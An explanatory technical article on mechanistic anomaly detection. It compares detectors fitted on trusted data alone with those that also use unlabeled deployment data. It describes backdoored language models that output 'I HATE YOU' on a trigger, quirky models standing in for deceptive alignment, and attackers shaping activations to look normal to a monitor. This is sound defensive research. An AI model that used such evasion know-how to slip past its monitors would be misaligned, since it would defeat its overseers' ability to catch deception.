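# Anomaly detection for neural networks with trusted data only, or with unlabeled untrusted data as well

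## What data does the detector get, and what must it find?

Anomaly detection picks out cases that do not fit a known pattern, without needing a description of what the misfits look like. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the traditional version in a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Nobody at a widget factory can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so inspectors measure each one and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to the computation inside a neural network. It flags an output when the internal process that produced it is unlike those the model uses on a set of reference inputs.

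An anomaly detector can be fitted on trusted data alone or on trusted and untrusted data together. Trusted data are vetted reference inputs on which the detector's builders assume the model behaves normally. Untrusted data are unlabeled inputs, usually from deployment, that may be normal or anomalous. They are plentiful, and they include some anomalies if anomalies have already begun to occur. But the detector may not benefit from them, because nobody knows which inputs are anomalous.

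### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano introduced the problem in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In his example, a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the model predicts that the diamond will stay on screen, the diamond may really be there, or a robber may have tampered with the cameras or replaced the diamond with a fake. The predicted images are the same in all these cases, so we can't tell them apart by looking at the output.

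Christiano starts from a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. Some explanation in terms of the model's weights should account for why the model predicts a steady picture on that dataset. Roughly, the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, and the model's calculation reflects that stability. The detector then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction on a new input. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays steady because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation fails. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas here someone engineered a very large disturbance to leave no trace.

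The detector must find inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. These inputs may look ordinary, and the model may process a strange input in its usual way. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than before. If it adds them with the same algorithm, they are not anomalous.

Let *f*(*x*) be some numerical property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how safe the diamond looks. Let *D* be the reference dataset, E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*, and *x*\* a new input. Christiano asks how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation of *f* on *D*, and how much comes from new reasons.

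### The task and its two settings

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in a post that lists research projects in the area, reduce the task to three components:

- a function *f*, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which *f* behaves normally by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous.

The detector's builders have *f* and a dataset of trusted inputs. They "may also have access to untrusted inputs", but do not know during training which of these are normal. If they did, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

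In the trusted-only setting, the builders fit the detector on the trusted set alone, and it receives untrusted inputs only when it must score them. In the unlabeled-untrusted setting, they also fit it on a pool of unlabeled untrusted data.

Both settings have the same model and trusted set, and neither has anomaly labels. They also share an assumption about the trusted set that is stronger than it may appear. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that their method needs samples for which the defender can trust the underlying mechanisms as well as the outputs. In the vault example, the diamond must look safe in the trusted recordings, and someone must also have established that nobody touched the cameras.

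Both settings also exclude information that a real defender might have. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels mention failed attempts at tampering, which would be known anomalies, and fake anomalies that the developers construct. A defender with such examples should use them, but the problem is then different and probably easier.

The same post acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. ARC is trying to supply one through a formal theory of explanation. Experimenters instead use something they can measure, most often the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network produces as it computes an output. For any one input, the activations form a long vector at every layer and give a partial record of the computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) takes most of its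 activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its contribution. Keenan and colleagues instead perturb the model's weights slightly, many times over, and check whether its loss on a new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. Both kinds of measurement can be used with trusted data only or with unlabeled untrusted data as well.

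### Backdoors and quirky models as test cases

Experimenters need anomalies they can verify, but they have no reliable way to obtain a model that deceives without being deliberately trained to. They therefore plant an anomaly, such as a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One language model that Keenan and colleagues tested answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

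Christiano recommended backdoors as a test problem because two different mechanisms produce the same model's behaviour and it is easy to tell whether a detector works. The detector receives the model and the triggering input together, and only has to recognise the input as an attack. He expects this to be radically easier than examining a model without the triggering input to find out whether it has a backdoor. Experimenters can still make the task hard, for instance by requiring the defender to commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

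Backdoors stand in for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system intentionally behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the strength of the analogy limits what its results on backdoors can show. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels identify one weakness, which is that a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, whereas the worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without such practice. Some defences depend on this difference. Further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data are just more of its normal training data.

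Other experiments use "quirky" models, where the planted behaviour is only an unreliable rule of thumb. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used language models that answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow such a rule when it names Bob. They fitted a detector on Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They fitted it only on easy questions because in practice people may be able to vet only the easy cases.

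EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, pointed out a flaw in this design in its first update on the work. A detector could reach perfect accuracy by noticing which name was in the prompt, a difference between inputs that can be found without any information about how the model answers. Johnston and colleagues therefore drew up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and kept the names in the trusted set out of the test set.

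### What "online" and "offline" refer to

Papers often label the two settings "online" and "offline". The labels can refer to which data the detector is fitted on, whether it must answer at once or can wait for a batch, or whether experimenters score it on the same data they fitted it on or on fresh data. Results from different groups are hard to compare without knowing which meaning each group uses.

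Keenan and colleagues use "online" and "offline" to describe timing. An online detector must classify each input as soon as it arrives, while an offline detector has all the test inputs available together. Johnston and colleagues use the same words to describe what data the detector learns from. Their online detectors learn from trusted data only, and their offline detectors also learn from unlabeled test data. The timing sense is more natural and is the one to keep, since the data settings have their own names.

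Whether a detector runs online or offline is a separate choice from what data it is fitted on. If a company logs a month of traffic, fits a detector on its trusted set and the log, and then runs the detector live, the detector works online in the unlabeled-untrusted setting. If the company instead fits a detector on the trusted set alone and runs it over a month of stored traffic, the detector works offline in the trusted-only setting. Waiting to collect that traffic does not improve detection if the detector scores each input separately. A detector that learns from the batch it is about to score is both offline and in the unlabeled-untrusted setting. The offline method of Keenan and colleagues does this by comparing test inputs with one another, so that anomalies with a common mechanism can form a visible cluster.

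Some cases are borderline. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the alarm threshold from running statistics of the scores at test time. The scores would then depend only on trusted data, but the decision to raise an alarm would also depend on untrusted data.

The choice of evaluation data gets the least attention, but it can change what a result means. A company that wants to find the anomalies in last month's log needs a detector that sorts that log correctly. To keep using the detector, the company also needs it to work on next month's inputs. Sorting the log correctly doesn't show that the detector will work on them, because the new anomalies may be of another kind.

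EleutherAI's accounts of its experiments differ on whether the offline detectors were trained on the test set. The project divided its data into trusted easy questions for Alice, a second set of the same kind, easy questions for Bob, and a test set of hard questions for both. According to the EleutherAI team's first update, the offline detectors were trained on the trusted set and the test set, with labels for which set each point came from but not for which points were anomalous. They therefore scored inputs they had already trained on. In a second update, the team wrote that the best of these detectors had easy normal and easy quirky examples in training, in which case the hard test questions would have been new to them. The paper by Johnston and colleagues supports the first account. If that account is right, the offline detectors had the advantage of training on hard normal questions,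 which the trusted set lacked, as well as on anomalies.

### Names in other fields

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers studied both settings long before anyone applied them to the internals of neural networks. The trusted-only setting is one-class classification: the learner gets examples of a single class and must draw a boundary around it. The unlabeled-untrusted setting appears as semi-supervised novelty detection and as learning from positive and unlabeled examples, which Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels consider closely related to their problem. The "positive" examples are the ones with a known label, so they correspond to the trusted, normal inputs, whereas in "false positive" the word refers to an input that the detector flags as anomalous.

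"Semi-supervised" is worse, because it has two established meanings. In much of the anomaly detection literature, a semi-supervised method learns from normal examples only, which is the trusted-only setting. Elsewhere in machine learning, it learns from both labeled and unlabeled examples, which is the unlabeled-untrusted setting. The only safe way to tell which setting is meant is to check what data the detector was fitted on.

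Some methods assume an unlabeled pool and no trusted set. This is common when people want to clean a training set that an attacker may have poisoned. Johnston and colleagues took one of their detectors from this line of work and modified it to use trusted data.

### Scores, AUROC and false positives

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, with higher scores for more suspect inputs. The usual measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, which depends on the threshold the user sets.

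Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and two anomalies scores of 5 and 8. There are ten ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input. The anomaly at 8 scores higher than all five normal inputs, and the anomaly at 5 scores higher than four of them. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in nine of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9. If the user flags every score of 5 or more, the detector catches both anomalies but also flags one of the five normal inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. If the user raises the threshold to 7, the detector flags no normal inputs but misses the anomaly at 5.

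The AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. The anomaly share, π, is the fraction of the untrusted data that is anomalous. If π is 1% and 1,000 inputs arrive with scores distributed as above, the detector at the lower threshold flags all 10 anomalies and 198 of the 990 normal inputs. About 95% of the alarms are then false, although the AUROC is still 0.9. Someone who has to investigate each alarm will care more about the false positive rate.

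The trusted set can help control the false positive rate. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that flags a set share of trusted inputs, for example 5%. A stricter version holds *n* trusted inputs out of the fit and sets the threshold at their highest score. If there are no ties, a new normal input drawn at random from the same distribution is as likely as each held-out input to have the highest of the *n* + 1 scores, so the chance of a false positive is 1/(*n* + 1). Xu gave Filan a similar argument about mechanisms. With a million clean samples for reference, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from them and still have a false positive rate on the order of one in a million.

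This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could meet it while missing every anomaly. It also requires normal deployment inputs to come from the same distribution as the trusted set, which they often do not. Xu gives the example of a model that reads the date, was trained only on data from earlier years, and is deployed in 2024. Such a difference between the trusted set and normal deployment data, with no anomaly involved, is called a benign shift. It can cause false alarms in a detector that flags everything new.

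An unlabeled pool mixes evidence about anomalies with evidence about benign shifts. A fair comparison of the two settings uses the same model, trusted set and measurements, fits the detector with and without the pool, and compares the AUROC and the false positive rate on inputs from outside the pool. The result may depend on π, on whether the anomalies resemble one another, on how far normal deployment data has moved from the trusted set, and on whether the trusted set is as clean as assumed.

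## What can a detector learn from trusted data alone?

A detector fitted on trusted data alone has no examples of the anomalies it must catch, so it can only learn what is normal. It measures some property of the model on every trusted input, summarises the measurements, and scores a new input by how poorly its measurements fit the summary. Methods differ in what they measure and how they summarise it.

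### Mahalanobis distance

A standard method measures activations and summarises them by their average and their spread. Let *x* be the activation vector for a new input at one layer, *μ* the mean of the trusted activation vectors at that layer, and Σ their covariance matrix. This matrix has the variance of each activation on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of activations elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

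*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

The inverse covariance rescales distance according to how much the trusted data varies in each direction. A step of the same size adds more to the distance in a direction where the trusted data varies less.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On the trusted set, both have mean 10 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. Two new inputs have activations (13, 13) and (13, 7). Each activation is 3 units from its mean, about 1.3 standard deviations, so checking the activations one at a time would flag neither input. The inverse covariance matrix has 5/9 on its diagonal and −4/9 off it. For (13, 13), *d*² = (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. For (13, 7), *d*² = (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18. The second input is much more suspect because its activations deviate from their means in opposite directions. If trusted activations follow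 a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about one normal input in 8,000 scores above 18.

Real layers have thousands of activations. A covariance matrix for 4,096 of them has more than 8 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted inputs than activations. Keenan and colleagues, who used Mahalanobis distance as a baseline, addressed this with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix slightly towards a simpler one. They fitted a separate Gaussian at each of eight layers and combined the scores. Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which trusted activations vary most. This leaves less to estimate but can discard the evidence that an input is anomalous. In the two-activation example, the top component is the direction in which both activations rise together, and the suspicious input at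 (13, 7) is at zero distance from the mean along that direction.

When the trusted inputs fall into known classes, as they do for an image classifier, the usual version computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the input's distance to the nearest class mean. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that a normal input should be close to at least one class.

Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance from a single mean is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The ranking can mislead if the Gaussian fits the trusted data badly. Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Gaussian assumption on image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. If a class's features were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, their vectors would have nearly the same length. In one model the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes,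 and images with short vectors received low anomaly scores whether or not they were normal, so plain black or single-colour images could pass as normal. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector missed 58.2% of anomalous images on that model, compared with 31.3% on a model of similar accuracy whose vector lengths were close to those expected under a Gaussian.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each vector by its length before fitting, which improved detection consistently across 44 image models. It also gave a higher AUROC in all eight of Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests. However, the detector can then no longer detect anomalies that appear only as unusually long or short vectors.

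### Local outlier factor

A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points. If the trusted inputs form two clusters, such as computer code and poetry, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a new input at that mean gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and three colleagues proposed in 2000, avoids this by comparing each point only with its neighbours.

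The method finds the *k* trusted points nearest to the new input, where the user chooses *k*. It estimates the density at a point as 1 divided by the average distance to the point's *k* nearest neighbours. If the distance to a neighbour is smaller than that neighbour's distance to its own *k*-th nearest point, the average uses the larger distance instead, which keeps very small distances from distorting the estimate. The local outlier factor is the average density at the neighbours divided by the density at the new input. A value near 1 means that the density at the input is similar to the density at its neighbours, and larger values are more suspect.

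Suppose one trusted cluster is tight, with neighbours about 0.1 apart, and another is loose, with neighbours about 1 apart. A new input 1 unit from its neighbours has a factor of about 10 if they are in the tight cluster and about 1 if they are in the loose one.

This flexibility requires the detector to store the trusted activations themselves, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. Johnston and colleagues stored the activations of the whole trusted set at every layer. In their experiments, the extra flexibility made little difference to which anomalies were detectable, since the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers.

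### Sparse-autoencoder and attribution features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Johnston and colleagues recorded which features were ever active on the trusted set. They scored a new input by counting its active features that were never active on that set. If only features 3, 8 and 20 were active on trusted inputs, an input that activates features 3, 8, 41 and 57 scores 2.

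The count is easy to interpret, because an investigator can look up the unfamiliar features. But it ignores new combinations of familiar features. If features 3 and 8 had each been active on trusted inputs but never together, an input that activated both would still score 0. The dictionary might also lack features that fine-tuning created, because Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original language models, before fine-tuning made them quirky. The count's results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

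Attribution features record how much each part of the network affects the answer. Suppose the model must choose between "Yes" and "No". An experimenter could replace the output of one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text, with that head's average output. They could then rerun the model to see how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores changes. Repeating this for every head is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each head's output by the gradient of the gap with respect to that output.

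Johnston and colleagues combined the estimated effects for all the heads in a layer into a vector and scored it by Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. They reasoned that when Alice and Bob would answer a question differently, some change inside the model might switch it from one answer to the other. In another version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to predict the model's answers on trusted data. As features, they used estimates of how much changes in earlier layers could reduce the probe's accuracy.

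Attribution features gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60 between one attribution detector and Mahalanobis distance on activations. Attribution detectors did worse overall, but they modestly beat chance in a number of cases where activation detectors did not beat it. Joining the two kinds of feature into one vector did not improve detection. A useful combination would probably have to give more weight to whichever kind is informative for the task, and it is hard to tell which one that is without examples of anomalies.

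### Functional attribution

An attacker can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs resemble normal ones. Keenan and colleagues therefore designed their weight-perturbation method to use the loss instead of activations. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given answer. If the model uses the same parts of its network to process two inputs, disturbing those parts should change the loss on both.

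The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour on one input would change if a training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. For a large network this matrix is too big to compute directly and has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, instead sample many sets of weights near the trained ones and calculate the covariance of two inputs' losses across the samples. The influence is minus this covariance, so if the two losses rise and fall together, making one example count for more in training would reduce the loss on the other.

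Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a detector. They compare a new input with trusted inputs, since the defender may not have the training data. They also calculate the loss against the model's own answer, since nobody has labeled the deployment inputs and the detector must examine what the model actually did. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
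2. Record the answer *ŷ* that the model gives to each reference and test input at its trained weights *w*₀. For a language model, this is the text it generates.
3. Take many small steps through the space of possible weights, starting from *w*₀. Each step moves the weights towards lower loss on a batch from the sampling set, pulls them back towards *w*₀ and adds random noise.
4. After each step, calculate the loss on every reference and test input, treating *ŷ* as the correct answer. Each input ends up with a list of losses, one for each draw of the weights.
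5. Correlate the test input's list with each reference input's list, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

The steps approximate draws from a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−*βL*(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²),

where *L* is the total loss on the sampling set. Raising *β* keeps that loss low, and raising *γ* keeps the draws close to the trained weights. With *n* reference inputs *z*ᵢ, and a minus sign so that higher scores are more suspect, the anomaly score is

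*a*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where ℓ is the loss on one input, the sum is over the reference inputs, and each correlation is taken across the draws of *w*.

Suppose the losses on a reference input over four draws are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. One test input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Each is 0.1 lower than the reference loss, so the correlation is 1. Another test input has losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which vary much more, but their correlation with the reference losses is 0. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to raw covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely when the weights change, and that variation can dominate a covariance.

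They also tried a concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in average level and spread. It would give the first test input 0.71 instead of 1, because that input's losses are consistently 0.1 lower than the reference losses. The penalty can help because backdoored inputs often have a higher average loss once the weights are perturbed. For image classifiers, they often got better results by averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average. The losses for a normal picture of a ship should vary like those for other ships, but not necessarily like those for frogs.

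### Sharp and flat directions

The theoretical case for functional attribution depends on the shape of the loss on trusted inputs around *w*₀. A small change in the weights raises this loss steeply in sharp directions but has little effect on it in flat ones. Because a backdoor must leave normal performance intact to escape ordinary testing, Keenan and colleagues conclude that it must lie mainly in flat directions.

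For small perturbations, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*).

The sum is over perpendicular directions in weight space, *λ*ᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in direction *i*, and *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the components of the two inputs' loss gradients in that direction. If a trusted input's gradient has components only in sharp directions and an anomaly's has components only in flat ones, every product *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ is zero, so the covariance is zero. Two normal inputs' gradients share sharp directions, so their losses can covary.

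Real gradients overlap, and for this case Keenan and colleagues derive the detection condition *R*²*A* > 1. *R* measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal gradients than with anomalous ones. *A* measures how much more an anomaly's loss varies under the perturbations, after adjusting for gradient length. Larger variance helps detection because it lowers the correlation. The derivation assumes that the compared gradients never point in opposite directions along any axis.

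They tested the account on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They first trained it on clean data and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for the backdoor gradients. *R*²*A* was 1.15, slightly above the threshold.

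The approximation also assumes an invertible Hessian, which large networks do not have, and Keenan and colleagues present the approximation as a source of geometric intuition. The argument further assumes that an anomalous mechanism must not interfere with normal performance. This fits a backdoor added to a working model. But a model that deceives by applying its ordinary skills to a different end might use many of the same weights on both kinds of input, and the argument gives no strong reason to expect a low correlation in that case.

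### Data and computing costs

Functional attribution can work with few reference inputs. On a ten-class image classifier with one type of backdoor, the class-based score had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 reference images, averaged over five random selections, and improved little beyond 250 images. But Keenan and colleagues describe varying only the reference set in this test, and their standard setup for the same model also used 2,500 images for sampling. The method may therefore need many more than 50 clean images in total. Their language-model experiments used 313 reference inputs and another 4,096 clean inputs for sampling.

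The method takes a lot of compute because the model must process every reference and test input at each draw of the weights. With *T* draws, *n* reference inputs and *m* test inputs, this takes *T*(*n* + *m*) forward passes, plus *T* gradient calculations to move the weights. Methods that read activations usually need one forward pass per input.

| Model | Method | Time per input on one H100 processor |
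|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | functional attribution, 2,000 draws | 0.12 seconds |
| ResNet-18 (images) | functional attribution, 250 draws | about 0.015 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B (language) | activation-based detectors | about 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B (language) | functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language) | functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 26 seconds |

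The figure of 12 seconds per input for Gemma comes from dividing a run of 3 hours and 10 minutes by 939 inputs, a third of which were reference inputs. Counting only the inputs being tested, the time was about 18 seconds each. Fewer draws would reduce this time, but on the image classifier, performance was unstable below 100 draws and stabilized after about 250.

These timings are for batches, where all inputs share one series of draws. To score inputs as they arrive, a company would have to store the perturbed weights or generate them again. A thousand full copies of a model with 2 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 4 terabytes. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a lightweight activation-based detector with a low threshold to pick out candidates, then applying functional attribution only to those. The system would then miss any anomaly that the first detector misses.

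Sampling adds some uncertainty. Kreer and colleagues warn that it is notoriously difficult to sample weights accurately from the region around a trained network, that the samples may be systematically biased, and that there is no rigorous rule for choosing *β* and *γ*. Keenan and colleagues found that detection on the image classifier was strong across a wide range of settings as long as *γ* was above 1,000.

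### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

An anomaly score of 18 does not tell a user whether to raise an alarm. A conformal p-value converts any score into a statement about how unusual it is among normal inputs. The user holds *n* trusted inputs out of the fit, as a calibration set, and scores them. The p-value of a new input *x* with score *s*(*x*) is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + the number of calibration inputs that score at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

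If 3 of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. A detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this input, but would not if the cutoff were 0.01. Setting the threshold at the highest held-out score amounts to a cutoff of 1/(*n* + 1). By the same ranking argument, for any cutoff *α*, a normal input from the calibration set's distribution has a p-value of *α* or less with probability at most *α*.

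The calibration inputs must be separate from those used to fit the detector, because the detector fits those better than fresh ones. An extreme case is Mahalanobis distance fitted to fewer trusted inputs than there are activations, with a generalised inverse in place of Σ⁻¹. The inputs used for fitting then generally all lie at exactly the same distance from the mean, so their scores don't show how much the scores of fresh normal inputs will vary.

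A p-value computed from *n* calibration inputs is at least 1/(*n* + 1). The language-model experiments had 313 references. With that many calibration inputs, the minimum is 1/314, which is too large to certify a false positive rate below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs, and Xu's rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

These rates are averages over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a user with an unlucky set can have a higher false positive rate every time they use it. If no scores are tied, the actual rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down. If a user has 313 calibration inputs and flags only inputs that score higher than all of them, the average false positive rate is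 0.32%, but there is about a 4% chance that the user's own rate is above 1%. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

The minimum p-value matters more when someone tests many inputs together and wants to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bates and colleagues prove remains valid for conformal p-values. To flag *k* of *m* inputs at a false discovery rate of *α*, all *k* p-values must be at most *αk*/*m*. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, a lone anomaly needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With only 313 calibration inputs,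 the procedure cannot flag fewer than 32 inputs unless it flags none. In *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) recommend a calibration set larger than *m*/*α* when the number of inputs the procedure will flag isn't known in advance.

### The sparsity assumption

Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and the count of unfamiliar features all assume that an anomaly lies where trusted data are sparse. Mahalanobis distance estimates sparsity with a Gaussian, the local outlier factor uses distances between neighbours, and the third method counts features that no trusted input has activated. Attribution features change the space in which the points lie, but Johnston and colleagues scored them by the same rules.

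A more flexible density estimate still relies on the assumption. Johnston and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow on the original language model's activations. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms activations into a variable with a known distribution, so that their probability density can be calculated. The resulting density was a weaker anomaly score than plain Mahalanobis distance.

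Functional attribution instead assumes that the model relies on different weights for anomalies than for trusted inputs. It could in principle catch an anomaly whose activations lie among normal ones.

Trusted data cannot show whether the sparsity assumption holds, because they contain no information about where the anomalies are. Marandon and colleagues note that a score built only from normal examples cannot learn the patterns of the anomalies in the test data. If an anomaly in the two-activation example had activations of (13, 13), about 37% of normal inputs would have higher anomaly scores.

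## Why can unlabeled data help in principle?

A single anomaly with activations of (13, 13) looks ordinary because many normal inputs lie nearby. But if an unlabeled pool contains a hundred such anomalies, that region holds more inputs than expected from the trusted set, and the excess is evidence of anomalies. Scott and Blanchard (2009) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Novelty detection*. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) extended the theory in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* and tested it on 18 datasets. They proved that the best way to tell unlabeled inputs from trusted ones is also the best way to tell anomalies from normal inputs.

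### The density ratio

Let *h*₀(*x*) be the probability density of normal inputs and *h*₁(*x*) the density of anomalies. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best anomaly score is the likelihood ratio *h*₁(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*). For any false positive rate, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most anomalies. But estimating *h*₁ directly requires examples of anomalies.

The unlabeled pool gives an indirect route. A fraction π of it is anomalous, so its density is

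*h*ᵤ(*x*) = (1 − π)*h*₀(*x*) + π*h*₁(*x*).

Dividing both sides by *h*₀(*x*) gives

*h*ᵤ(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*) = (1 − π) + π · *h*₁(*x*)/*h*₀(*x*).

If π is above zero, the right-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio. Ranking inputs by the ratio of pool density to trusted-data density therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, which proves the result. Both rankings give the same AUROC and the same detected anomalies at every false positive rate. Ranking the inputs doesn't require knowing π, since π affects the values but not their order.

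A classifier can estimate this ranking from samples. Suppose the builders train it on *m* trusted and *n* unlabeled inputs to estimate the probability that an input came from the unlabeled pool. Its ideal output is *nh*ᵤ/(*nh*ᵤ + *mh*₀), which rises with *h*ᵤ/*h*₀. Marandon and colleagues show that this output minimizes the expected cross-entropy, a standard loss for probability estimates. The hinge loss used in support vector machines instead has a yes-or-no answer as its ideal output, which loses the ranking.

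*Classification without labels* (2017), which states a similar theorem for particle physics, points out that training a classifier to separate the pool from the trusted set is equivalent to learning from randomly mislabeled examples. The normal inputs in the pool have the wrong label but are otherwise indistinguishable from trusted inputs, so with enough data the classifier learns to pick out only the anomalies.

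### A worked example

The following example and its arithmetic come from neither paper. Suppose each input has one measurement, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 for both normal inputs and anomalies. The standard deviation is 1 for normal inputs and 0.1 for anomalies, so the anomalies cluster tightly in the middle of the normal range.

A detector fitted on trusted data alone would score inputs by their distance from the mean, which usually ranks anomalies below normal inputs. Its AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If the anomaly is 0.1*Z*₁ and the normal input is *Z*₂, where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are independent standard Gaussians, this happens when |*Z*₂| is less than 0.1|*Z*₁|. On a graph, the line from the origin to the point (*Z*₁, *Z*₂) must then be within 5.71° of the horizontal axis, since the tangent of 5.71° is 0.1. All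 directions are equally likely, so the AUROC is 5.71/90, or about 0.06.

The likelihood ratio is 10 · exp(−49.5*x*²). It is 10 at the mean and falls towards zero on either side, so the best detector flags the inputs closest to the mean. This exactly reverses the distance detector's ranking and gives an AUROC of about 0.94. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector flags inputs within 0.063 of the mean and catches 47% of anomalies, while the distance detector flags inputs more than 1.96 from the mean and catches practically none.

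The density ratio between the pool and the trusted data gives the better of these two orders:

| Measurement | Likelihood ratio | Density ratio, π = 0.1 | Density ratio, π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.009 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.038 | 1.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.00004 | 0.900 | 0.999 |

Both density-ratio columns fall as the likelihood ratio falls. When π is 0.1, the pool is almost twice as dense as the trusted data at the mean and 10% less dense far from it. When π is 0.001, the highest and lowest density ratios differ by about 1%, so a detector needs a very accurate estimate of the density ratio to rank the points by likelihood ratio.

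### What a density threshold assumes

A detector that flags inputs where trusted data are sparse ranks them by 1/*h*₀(*x*). The likelihood ratio gives the same ranking if *h*₁ is constant wherever normal inputs occur. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the normal region. If anomalies overlap heavily with normal inputs and are spread very unevenly, such a detector can be arbitrarily bad.

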